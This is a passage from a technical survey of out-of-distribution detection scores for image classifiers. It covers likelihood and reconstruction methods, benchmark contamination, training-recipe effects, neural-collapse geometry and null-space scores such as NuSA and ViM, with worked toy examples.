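The last factor is the same for every input, so the ranking depends only on the ratio of the two densities. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test catches more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate than thresholding this ratio. A change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. But computing the ratio requires p(x | OOD), the density of the OOD inputs, which nobody knows in advance.

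Glow's figures show how much that missing density matters. House numbers take 2.06 bits per dimension to encode with a Glow trained on house numbers, and 2.39 with one trained on CIFAR-10. Over a whole picture, the density is therefore about 2^1020 times as high under the house-number model. House numbers look familiar when scored with the CIFAR-10 model alone, but comparing their densities under the two models would correctly identify the house-number data as their more likely source.

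Li and colleagues illustrate the argument with one-dimensional data. ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The optimal ratio of OOD to ID density is exp(2x − 2), so inputs with larger x are more suspicious. Scoring by this ratio gives an AUROC of 92.1%. Scoring by the true ID density gives only 85.5%, because it also gives low scores to negative values, which rarely come from the OOD group. A Gaussian model with its mean moved far to the left fits the ID data badly, but it ranks the inputs almost exactly as the optimal ratio does.

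That model works only because we know which side the OOD inputs lie on. If half of them came from a Gaussian with mean −2 instead, the ratio would be proportional to exp(2x) + exp(−2x), which grows with the distance from 0, so the true ID density would rank inputs optimally. Density can therefore be a reasonable choice when OOD inputs may lie in any direction, but no score is optimal against every kind of OOD data.

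The corrections above can be understood as guesses about the unknown density of OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues substitute a model of perturbed training data for this density, and Serrà and colleagues substitute the code lengths of a compressor. Using p(x) alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed in the coordinates used to compute p(x).

### Better models can be worse detectors

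Li and colleagues used three kinds of model to test whether a better model of the training data always detects OOD inputs better. If it did, researchers could wait for generative models to improve.

In the first test, they fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. The likelihood of the ID data fell at every step, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, the set of new classes from the first section, rose steadily.

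This result shows that a better fit to the training data can make detection worse. It comes from one network and unnormalised features, so it does not contradict the success of Mahalanobis++, which uses the covariance of normalised features.

The second test used flows of different sizes, trained on celebrity faces, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The flows with the lowest likelihoods were poor detectors. As likelihood increased, the AUROC first rose and then fell.

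For the third test, Li and colleagues scored images by the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. This loss approximates a bound on the likelihood by measuring how well the model removes noise from a picture. The score worked reasonably well for iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on textures. The generator often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never been trained on them. Scores that measure reconstruction directly have the same weakness.

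### Rebuilding the picture

An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses an input into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimises the difference between the input x and its reconstruction x̂. The usual score is minus the squared error:

R(x) = −‖x − x̂‖²

Reconstruction scores rely on a network trained only on familiar pictures being bad at rebuilding unfamiliar ones. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it only ensures a low error on the training pictures.

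A linear autoencoder illustrates the problem. When trained optimally, it is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the k directions in which the training data vary most and discards the rest. An input's reconstruction error depends only on its components in the discarded directions. The error is therefore zero for any input that lies within the kept directions, even if it is a thousand times further out than any training image.

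Deep autoencoders can also reproduce edges and plain areas that occur in all kinds of pictures. A small code limits this but makes familiar pictures harder to rebuild, while a large code lets the autoencoder rebuild almost any picture. The error also depends on complexity, because the decoder can get little wrong in a picture of a single colour. In a variational autoencoder whose decoder is a Gaussian with fixed variance, the squared error is, up to scale and a constant, one of the terms in the bound on the likelihood. This helps explain why reconstruction and likelihood can fail on the same simple pictures.

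Newer methods damage the picture before the network restores it, which makes the task harder. In masked-image modelling, a network learns to fill in hidden patches. MoodCat, one of the methods surveyed by Lu and colleagues, hides part of a picture and has a generator fill it in to match the classifier's predicted label. If the classifier has labelled a picture of a crab as "clapping", the new parts should fit that label, and the result should look clearly different from the original. The method therefore depends on both the classifier's prediction and the generator.

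MOOD also uses masked-image modelling, but only to train the network. Its score is a Mahalanobis distance between features, so it counts here as a feature-based score, although Lu and colleagues list it under reconstruction.

Diffusion models offer another way of damaging the picture. Lu and colleagues describe three methods:

- Graham and colleagues add noise to a picture, let a diffusion model remove it, and compare the result with the original using more than one measure of error. The amount of noise controls how much information survives. It works like the size of an autoencoder's code, except that users can change it after training.
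- LMD damages the picture, for example by masking parts of it, and has a diffusion model restore it. A familiar picture should come back almost unchanged, while an unfamiliar one should move towards the training data.
- DiffGuard uses an already trained diffusion model and steers the reconstruction so that differences in meaning between an OOD picture and its reconstruction become larger.

The first two depend on choosing the right amount of damage. With too little, the model can restore even an unfamiliar picture from the remaining pixels, while too much makes it generate a new picture, so familiar inputs also have large errors. Li and colleagues added noise to textures at steps 49, 98 and 147 of 249, where a higher step means more noise. The Diffusion Transformer often rebuilt the textures accurately, so the problem of restoring unfamiliar pictures was not confined to very light noise.

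### Rebuilding the features

Reconstruction can also start from a classifier's features, and this gives a very different kind of score. PCA on the training features keeps the k directions with the most variance. The reconstruction error of a new input is

error = Σ_{i>k} y_i²

where y_i is the input's deviation from the overall mean along direction i. The class-free Mahalanobis distance uses the same deviations with different weights. PCA gives the first k directions a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1, while the Mahalanobis distance gives each direction a weight of 1/λ_i, where λ_i is the variance of the training features in that direction.

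In the toy network, the training features vary most along the line from the dog mean to the cat mean, and least in the third feature, which the head ignores. The errors for the five test inputs depend on how many directions we keep:

| Input | Error with one direction kept | Error with two directions kept |
|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary cat | 0 | 0 |
| B, odd only in the ignored feature | 9 | 9 |
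| C, between the two classes | 0 | 0 |
| D, a cat and a dog together | 8 | 0 |
| E, weakly activated | 18 | 0 |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs | about 4.1 | about 0.96 |

With one direction kept, reconstruction rejects B, D and E but misses C, the same result as the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. With two directions kept, reconstruction rejects only B. In this example, adding reconstruction to a distance score would therefore help little, whereas adding MSP would make it possible to reject C as well.

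Kernel PCA applies a nonlinear transformation to the features before running PCA. It can describe curved clusters that ordinary PCA would cover with a flat subspace. However, it starts from the classifier's features, so it cannot recover information the encoder has discarded. A generative model of pixels can use that information. A later section covers combining reconstruction with a classifier's own score.

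### The cost of extra models

Most of these scores require at least one network in addition to the classifier:

| Score | Additional networks | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood or typicality | One generative model | One pass |
| Complexity correction | One generative model | One pass and one compression |
| Likelihood ratio | Two generative models | Two passes |
| WAIC | Five generative models | Five passes |
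| Autoencoder error | One autoencoder | One pass |
| Diffusion reconstruction | One diffusion model | From a few passes to hundreds |
| PCA on features | None | One small matrix multiplication |

Flows for images often have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to Kirichenko and colleagues. At four bytes each, 200 million parameters take up 800 MB. WAIC also multiplies the training time because it needs five models. Choi and colleagues trained each of their Glows for 200,000 steps on one graphics processor.

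Diffusion reconstruction can be the slowest of these scores to compute at test time. If the model removes noise one step at a time, reconstructing one image from steps 49, 98 and 147 takes 294 passes through the network. Faster samplers skip most of the steps. PCA on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 takes far less computation. With 1,000 directions kept, it needs about 8 MB of memory and 2 million multiplications per input.

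## From 2021: benchmarks in which no family wins everywhere

Most papers that propose a score report that it beats earlier ones, but each paper uses its own networks, OOD sets and tuning data. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on the same 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. None of the three was consistently best, and their ranking could also change when training data were scarce.

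In the toy network, for example, log-sum-exp wins on OOD inputs that resemble E and MSP wins on those that resemble D, so a researcher who tests on only one kind will find a clear winner.

### Common benchmarks

*OpenOOD* (2022) put more than 30 methods into one code base, and its second version, by Zhang and colleagues, covers nearly 40. The benchmark tests every post-hoc score on the same trained networks and OOD sets, with the same validation data for tuning and the same metrics, mainly AUROC and FPR95. The known classes come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K or a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The second version also has a "full-spectrum" test, which counts restyled or corrupted pictures of known classes as ID. Detectors did considerably worse on this test because many reject known objects shown in a new style.

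Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every dataset. ASH, for example, was among the strongest scores for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K but did much worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10. They ran all the scores under the same conditions, so differences in set-up between papers could no longer explain such reversals.

### Known objects in the "unknown" pictures

A shared benchmark can still mislead if its OOD sets contain known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected samples from the OOD sets used with ImageNet-1K. In some sets, more than half of the sampled images showed an object from one of the thousand classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, distinguish two causes. An OOD class can overlap with a known one, as "hayfield" does with "hay", or an image can happen to include a known object, such as an airplane in a picture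 of the sky.

Contamination raises every detector's error rate and can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detector 1 accepts 10% of the truly unknown pictures and 90% of those with a known object, while detector 2 accepts 20% and 60%. On a clean OOD set, detector 1 is better, with an FPR95 of 10% against 20%. If 40% of the set contains known objects, detector 1 gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 42% and detector 2 gets 36%, so detector 1 looks worse because it recognises more of the known objects.

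Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 pictures from each of eleven OOD sets and removed those with known objects, which left 2,715 of 4,400. They also released NINCO, a new set of 5,879 pictures from 64 classes that they checked one by one. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, later ran 21 scores on both the full and the cleaned sets, using EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. These are the lowest FPR95 values for seven of the sets, with the score that achieved each one:

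| OOD set | Pictures kept, of 400 | Full set | Cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 1.2% (ViM) | 0.5% (ViM) |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8% (Mahalanobis++) | 4.3% (NECO) |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2% (Mahalanobis++) | 9.7% (Mahalanobis++) |
| SSB hard | 208 | 33.1% (ViM) | 24.0% (energy) |
| Species | 172 | 40.2% (Mahalanobis) | 15.1% (Mahalanobis++) |
| Places | 153 | 25.3% (NNGuide) | 9.2% (Mahalanobis++) |
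| SSB easy | 151 | 30.0% (NECO) | 7.3% (GEN) |

The two SSB sets contain other classes from the full ImageNet collection. NECO is the share of a feature vector's length that lies within the main directions of the training features. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to nearby training images.

Cleaning lowered the best FPR95 on all eleven sets and changed the winning score on seven. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since a rate of 7.3% measured on 151 pictures has a standard error of about two points. The drop of nearly 23 points on SSB easy is far too large to be due to chance.

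The removed pictures differ from ordinary ID pictures, however. If 62% of Places contained known objects and the detector treated those pictures like other ID pictures, it would accept 95% of them and its FPR95 would be at least 59%, but the actual figure was 25.3%. Many of the known objects in Places are probably small or in the background, so the network may not recognise them.

### Separating new classes from new styles

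NINCO's pictures come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a detector might reject them for their style. *ImageNet-OOD*, a set of 637 new classes by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, reduces this problem by using pictures from the larger collection to which ImageNet-1K belongs, so that the two sets differ mainly by semantic shift. Yang and colleagues found that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and that newer scores improve little on MSP when only the classes are new. On a benchmark that mixes the two shifts, a score can therefore lead mainly because it detects unfamiliar styles.

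The shared origin is a drawback because developers often pretrain networks on that larger collection, as Krumpl and colleagues point out in *ICONIC-444*. Such a network may have seen the supposedly unknown classes with their labels, which could make those classes easier to detect.

Krumpl and colleagues avoided both problems by photographing objects themselves. They used a prototype of an industrial sorting machine, in which objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera, always in the same light and against the same blue background. The dataset has more than 3.1 million pictures in 444 classes, mostly food. They ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, so a picture in one class is unlikely to show an object from another. Each object appears only once, which rules out near-duplicates in the training and test data.

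The benchmark has four classification tasks. The smallest has seven classes, all almond products, and the largest has 324 classes of food. In another, the known classes are twelve kinds of wheat that a layperson could hardly distinguish, and the near-OOD inputs come from 375 other classes in the dataset. These inputs share the machine, lighting and background with the wheat, so a detector has to respond to the object itself. The benchmark also includes ordinary photographs from public datasets as "extreme" OOD inputs. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 post-hoc scores and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved even for the far and extreme groups, which look easy to a person.

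### A test set made of ImageNet's own mistakes

Rozumnyi and colleagues instead looked for OOD pictures inside ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet-1K's validation set and left 2,597 without a valid class. Two annotators examined each of these using a description from a language model, a reverse image search and examples of similar known classes, and a third annotator joined them where they disagreed. They decided that 962 pictures did show a known class, and they could not settle another 980. The remaining 655 show 522 kinds of thing outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

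These pictures are hard by construction, because the original labelling had already assigned each one to a known class by mistake. ImageNet's training labels probably contain the same kind of error. If the training set also has barbs labelled as rays, the network has learned to classify them as rays. Such a picture is OOD by class but may not be unusual in the distribution that produced the training data.

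Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the 21 scores on eight networks. The table gives FPR95 in percent for ten of these scores on four of the networks. The DINOv3 network is very large and was trained on unlabelled images, and only its linear head was trained on ImageNet.

| Score | ResNet-50 | SwinV2-B | EVA02-L | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Energy | 88.9 | 73.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
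| ASH | 86.4 | 95.1 | 87.2 | 94.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5 | 85.5 | 75.3 | 84.0 |
| NAC | 96.6 | 73.3 | 66.9 | 78.2 |
| ViM | 87.0 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0 | 84.6 | 66.7 | 93.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.7 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3 | 76.5 | 65.0 | 74.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2 | 75.6 | 65.0 | 64.4 |

Relative Mahalanobis++ applies Ren and colleagues' subtraction to features scaled to equal length. Some version of the Mahalanobis score was best on six of the eight networks and within 2.3 points of the best on the other two. The Mahalanobis family therefore comes closest to winning everywhere, but only with the right choice of version. On DINOv3, its results range from 64.4%, the best of all, to 93.0%, worse than almost everything else. NAC, which checks whether training images produced similar activations, is best on SwinV2-B and close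 to the worst on ResNet-50.

Small gaps in this table mean little, because with 655 pictures a rate of 65% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Comparing two scores on the same pictures reduces the uncertainty by an amount that depends on how often they accept the same ones.

No classifier trained on ImageNet's labels got below 64.4% with any of the 21 scores, so even the best pairing of classifier and score accepted almost two thirds of the OOD pictures. By comparison, EVA02-L reached 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on *ImageNet-OOD*. Models that match pictures with text can get below 64.4%. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of every known class and added them as extra names. They scored each picture by the share of its total similarity that fell on the known names, and the best model reached about 51%. When they instead added the correct names of the 522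 unknown kinds, the same model reached 6.0%. Its features could therefore separate the pictures, but only with names that nobody would have in advance.

### How training changes the order

Most benchmarks test scores on networks with a standard training recipe. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, varied only the recipe across 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, including adversarial training, contrastive learning, many kinds of data augmentation and modern schedules designed for high accuracy. They ran 21 scores on every network, with eight OOD sets that ranged from NINCO to handwritten digits and synthetic images. They tuned the scores that needed it on a validation set with both ID and OOD images.

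Several earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues found this only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, 76.2%. Below that level, accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.38, and most of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Above it, the correlation was only −0.08, which suggests that higher accuracy no longer predicts better detection on average.

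The decline varied widely between scores. On the more accurate networks, ReAct and SCALE lost the most, GEN lost hardly anything, and KL matching, which compares an input's softmax probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, did not decline. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the losses to strong regularisation, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logit, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

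Label smoothing, a common part of modern training recipes, can limit the gaps between logits. The target probability for the correct class might be 0.9001 instead of 1, with 0.0001 for each of the other 999 classes. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.9001/0.0001) ≈ 9.1. Widening the gap further raises the loss, whereas it would always lower ordinary cross-entropy. A picture that the network could classify with a gap of 15 therefore ends up near 9.1, closer to an unfamiliar picture with a gap of 8, and any score that relies on the size of the gap separates the two less clearly.

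These results make it harder to generalize about whole families. ReAct, SCALE and GEN all end in a score computed from logits, but the same change of recipe affects them very differently. Many published rankings may also reflect how well each score suits the standard recipe.

### Twenty-two scores under rank tests

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, studied when each kind of score works by comparing 22 scores on 280 versions of VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on 40 vision transformers, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 20 broader categories of CIFAR-100, or TinyImageNet. They trained VGG-13 in three ways: with ordinary cross-entropy, with a method that gives the network hints about the label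 in exchange for a penalty, and with a method that adds an option to abstain.

They grouped the OOD sets by their distance from the known classes in the features of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They used four different distance measures, and a clustering algorithm then formed near, middle and far groups. The grouping doesn't use the detectors' results, so it avoids the circularity in the groups that Zhang and colleagues formed for ImageNet-1K. House numbers are in the middle group for the CIFAR networks and in the far group for TinyImageNet. But there are only six OOD sets: three of scenes, one mostly of scenes in varied surroundings, one of textures and one of house numbers. "Near" therefore means the nearest of these six, which is a looser standard than in *OpenOOD*, where it means pictures of similar objects.

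Their main metric is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. To compute it, we accept inputs in order of their score, starting with the highest. At each point we record the share of all inputs that are both accepted and failures, and we then average over all points. A failure here is an OOD input, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare the OOD inputs only with correctly classified ID inputs. If a share π of the test inputs is OOD, the definition gives

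AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2

Lower is better. For one network and one test set, π is fixed, so AUGRC puts the scores in the same order as AUROC.

They then compared ranks instead of averaging the raw values, because the scale of those values differs between datasets. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks of the scores differ at all, and Conover's test compares every pair. These tests identify a "top clique", a group that includes the winner and in which no two scores differ significantly. The pairwise tests use a 5% level without correcting for the number of comparisons. A correction would not remove any score from a top clique, but it might add some that were excluded.

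Three of the scores that did well need a short definition:

- CTM is the largest cosine similarity between the features and a row of the head: CTM(x) = max_k w_kᵀz / (‖w_k‖ ‖z‖), where w_k is row k of W.
- fDBD averages the distances from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and each other class, then divides by the distance from the features to the mean of all training features.
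- The residual score works like PCA reconstruction of the features but measures deviations from a different point than the training mean.

| Network | Catching mistakes | Near OOD | Middle | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | CTM, fDBD, energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Fine-tuned transformer | GEN, MSP | No clear leader | Kernel PCA reconstruction | pNML, residual, ViM |

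In the near group, the best scores for transformers included PCA reconstruction, ViM, the maximum logit, NNGuide and Mahalanobis++, depending on the training data. pNML estimates how much the network's answer would change if its head were refitted to the input with each possible label.

Scores based on probabilities were best at catching misclassified ID inputs on both kinds of network but seldom led in OOD detection. This supports Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 decision to treat the two tasks separately. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose each score's settings on ID validation data, by how well the score caught mistakes. That kept OOD data out of the tuning, but the chosen settings may not have suited OOD detection.

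CTM, fDBD and NNGuide, the winners for far OOD inputs on VGG-13, are hybrids in this report's terms, or close to it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier list them with the feature-based scores, but all three also use the head. In CTM, for example, the numerator is a logit apart from the constants b_k, and dividing by ‖z‖ brings in the rest of the features. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13, but both rarely reached a top clique on these networks.

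In the toy network, CTM accepts 95% of ID inputs at a threshold of about 0.86. It rejects B and C (both 0.80), D (0.71) and E (0.32), but accepts the very faint cat (1, 0, 0), which gets the maximum score of 1. fDBD gives C the same value as the ordinary cat, because C's distances to the boundary and to the overall mean are smaller by the same factor. CTM and fDBD can therefore disagree about a particular input, even though they lead the same columns of the table.

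Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the change from near to far OOD sets to the length of the features. Doubling D's features to (8, 8, 0) raises its maximum logit from 4 to 8 but leaves its CTM value at 0.71. If far OOD inputs sometimes have unusually long features, energy and the maximum logit will make them look familiar, while scores that divide by a length will not. The rankings are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because near and far sets also differ in many other ways.

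### Neural collapse

Because different scores won on the transformers, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the geometry of each network's features. When a classifier trains for long enough, its last hidden layer tends towards a simple arrangement that Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. Each class's features shrink towards their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far apart as possible, so with K classes the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1). The rows of the head line up with these means, and the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

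Eight numbers, computed from the head and the training features, describe how close a network has come to this arrangement. All of them are zero at full collapse:

- Unequal length: the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average, once for the class means and once for the rows of the head.
- Unequal angles: the standard deviation of the cosines between all pairs, again for both the means and the rows.
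- Missing separation: the average of |cosine + 1/(K − 1)| over all pairs, for both.
- Variation within classes: Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K², where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks a pseudoinverse.
- Misalignment between head and means: ‖W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖², where the rows of M are the centred class means.

The last number equals 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine between the two matrices when we treat each as one long vector. Averaged over each training dataset, it was between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13, so c was at least 0.94. For the transformers it was between 0.85 and 1.27, so c was between 0.37 and 0.57.

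In the toy network, the centred means are (2, −2, 0) and (−2, 2, 0), and the head's rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). This gives c = 0.71 and a misalignment of 0.59. Changing the rows to (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) reduces the misalignment to zero but leaves the predicted probabilities the same. The misalignment therefore depends partly on differences in the head that do not affect the predicted probabilities.

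Collapse may explain why CTM works well on some networks. If each class's features are at their mean and the matching row of the head points in the same direction as that mean, nearly every ID input has a cosine close to 1 with one of the rows, so an input whose features point elsewhere is easy to distinguish. CTM did best on the VGG-13 networks trained on TinyImageNet, which had the least variation within classes. fDBD, which doesn't require the head to align with the means, did well on CIFAR-100, where that alignment was weakest.

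The fine-tuned transformers had collapsed much less. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that pretraining on ImageNet left them with features that the new task does not need, covering many kinds of objects. An OOD picture can activate these features, and residual and reconstruction scores would then detect it. They describe this explanation as exploratory. All eight numbers come from training inputs and the head, so none directly measures where OOD inputs end up.

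They tested the link with a Mantel test. For every pair of network configurations, they computed how much the two differed in the eight measurements and how much they differed in their rankings of the 22 scores, then correlated the two sets of differences. They shuffled the configurations 9,999 times to see how large a correlation chance would produce. The correlation was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three training methods on VGG-13 and 0.70 for the transformers, with p-values of at most 0.002.

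Networks with similar geometry tend to favour similar scores. Accuracy does not fully explain this, because correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 remained after controlling for performance on ID data. The training dataset explains more of it, but the link was still significant in three of the four groups after also controlling for the dataset. These correlations do not show that collapse causes the rankings. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest testing this by training networks with controlled degrees of collapse and checking whether the rankings change with it.

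They also projected the features onto their main directions before computing a score. On VGG-13, one projection for all classes improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but it still did not enter a top clique. On the transformers, the largest gains came from a separate projection for each predicted class.

### Choosing scores from geometry alone

If geometry predicts the rankings, a developer could measure a new network's geometry and choose a score without OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the VGG-13 networks to train a logistic regression for each score that predicts from the eight measurements whether the score will be competitive. They applied these regressions unchanged to 56 ResNet-18 networks and obtained a shortlist of about eight scores for each network.

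The cost of a shortlist is its regret, the AUGRC of the best score on the list minus that of the best of all 22. The table compares three choices, in the paper's units:

| Choice | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM, the best fixed choice | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist reduces regret relative to the best fixed choice by 55%, 75% and 80% in the near, middle and far groups. Much of that reduction comes from having eight scores instead of one. A random list of eight out of 22 contains at least one of the three best scores 76% of the time, and it achieves more than half of the reduction in the near and far groups and about four fifths in the middle group. The predicted shortlist still reduces regret by 36%, 36% and 65% compared with the random list.

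The regret also holds only if someone picks the best score on the list, and a developer with eight candidates would not know which one that is without OOD data.

The gain did not carry over to more distant kinds of network. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predicted one. For networks pretrained without labels, the predictor failed on the far group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that their method selects scores well only between closely related convolutional networks. On the ImageNet models, Mahalanobis++ was the best single score most often, in 34% of comparisons, although it had rarely been competitive on the smaller datasets.

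### What a change of winner says about complementarity

Even when the best family changes from one OOD set to another, the families may not complement each other within any single set. Suppose score 1 catches 80 of 100 inputs in one OOD set and 70 of 100 in another, while score 2 catches 70 and 80. Across the pooled sets, each score must catch some inputs that the other misses. Within each set, however, the weaker score's 70 catches may all be among the stronger score's 80, so using both would catch no more than using the stronger score alone.

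On the pooled sets, the two scores together detect at least 160 of 200 inputs, compared with 150 for either alone. But if their combined false-alarm rate is held to 5%, the pair may lose more than those ten extra detections.

Two scores can also complement each other when one always ranks first. If score 1 detects 80 of the 100 out-of-distribution inputs in every set and score 2 detects 50, score 1 always ranks first, but score 2 might detect all 20 inputs that score 1 misses.

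The totals for EVA02-L on Fi-ImageNet-1k are little help in judging how far two scores complement each other. Mahalanobis++ detects 35.0% of the OOD images and MSP detects 29.5%. Together they detect between 35.0% and 64.5%, with a false-alarm rate between 5% and 10%, and the published figures are compatible with both ends of each range. The floor of 64.4% therefore limits what a developer can achieve by choosing one of the 21 scores, but not what a combination could achieve.

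Only results for individual inputs, counted at a shared false-alarm budget, can settle the matter.

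## From 2022: scores that join logits with what the logits leave out

In some networks, the features contain information that the logits lack, because the head maps a long feature vector to a shorter vector of logits. This is the usual argument for hybrid scores, which use both logits and features, but it does not apply to every network. Where it does apply, the extra information helps only if OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in the part that the head discards.

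### Changes that leave every logit the same

The null space of W is the set of all vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to the features has no effect on the logits:

W(z + v) + b = Wz + Wv + b = Wz + b

In the toy network, the null space is the axis of the third feature, so A and B have the same logits. With K classes and d features, the null space has at least d − K dimensions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 dimensions of its features have no effect on the logits. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 has 512 features and 100 classes, so at least 412 dimensions have no effect.

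If some change in the features raises all logits by the same amount, softmax probabilities lose that direction too. In the toy network, this direction is (1, 1, 0), and A and E lie three steps apart along it.

The argument fails for ViT-B, a common vision transformer with only 768 features. If its 1,000-class head has full rank, the null space contains only the zero vector, and the logits determine the features exactly:

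z = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(ℓ − b)

The 1,000 logits are therefore enough to compute a Mahalanobis distance. Information is lost only when a score such as MSP or log-sum-exp reduces them to one number. Features can still add information to such a score on ViT-B, but that information doesn't come from the null space.

### NuSA and the residual

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, built a detector on this argument. They showed that noise from the null space can make a picture unrecognisable without changing the network's output. Their score, NuSA, is the share of the feature vector's length that lies outside the null space:

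NuSA(x) = ‖z_W‖ / ‖z‖

where z_W is the part of z that lies in the space spanned by the rows of W. In the toy network, B gets 4/5 = 0.8 and the other four inputs get 1. About 95% of ID inputs score above 0.965, so NuSA rejects B and nothing else.

Cook and colleagues added NuSA to the training loss of a small network, rather than applying it to a finished classifier. They treated some CIFAR-10 classes as known and used the others as outliers. NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but did worse than nearest neighbours. The small network received its inputs from a larger one that had already learned all ten classes, so the outliers were not entirely new.

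Wang and colleagues applied NuSA to BiT, a ResNet variant, after it had been trained on ImageNet. With textures as OOD inputs, NuSA reached an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 86.9% for the best score that used only logits or probabilities.

They did even better with the residual, at 97.7%. The residual is the length of the part of z outside the D directions in which the training features are largest. It resembles PCA's reconstruction error, but it measures features from the point where all logits are zero instead of from the training mean. When there are more classes than features, such a point generally doesn't exist, so the method uses the closest approximation.

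The null space depends on the head, but the residual depends on the training features and can include directions that affect the logits, as long as training images hardly vary along them. The residual is therefore available even on ViT-B, which has no null space.

NECO uses a ratio similar to NuSA's, but replaces the rows of W with the main directions of the training features, so in this form it uses no logits. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace NECO to the geometry of neural collapse.

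### ViM: the residual as an extra class

NuSA and the residual do not measure which class an input resembles. Wang and colleagues designed ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, to add that information:

1. Compute the residual r(x). On networks with more than 1,500 features they kept D = 1,000 directions, and on smaller ones 512.
2. Multiply it by a constant α, the average largest logit of the training pictures divided by their average residual.
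3. Add α · r(x) to the list of logits, as the "virtual logit" of an extra class.
4. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits. A high probability for the extra class means that the input is probably OOD.

The probability of the extra class is

P₀ = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_k exp(ℓ_k))

and therefore log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) = αr − LSE. The left-hand side rises with P₀, so both sides rank inputs in the same order. With this report's sign convention, ViM is equivalent to

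ViM(x) = LSE(x) − α · r(x)

The virtual class is thus a way of choosing how much weight the residual gets against the energy score.

In the toy network with D = 2, the residual is the absolute value of the third feature. It averages 0.40 over ID inputs and the largest logit averages 4.0, so α is about 10:

| Input | Log-sum-exp | Virtual logit | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary cat | 4.02 | 0 | 4.0 |
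| B, odd only in the ignored feature | 4.02 | 30 | −26 |
| C, between the two classes | 2.74 | 0 | 2.7 |
| D, a cat and a dog together | 4.69 | 0 | 4.7 |
| E, weakly activated | 1.02 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs | about 2.5 | – | about −6 |

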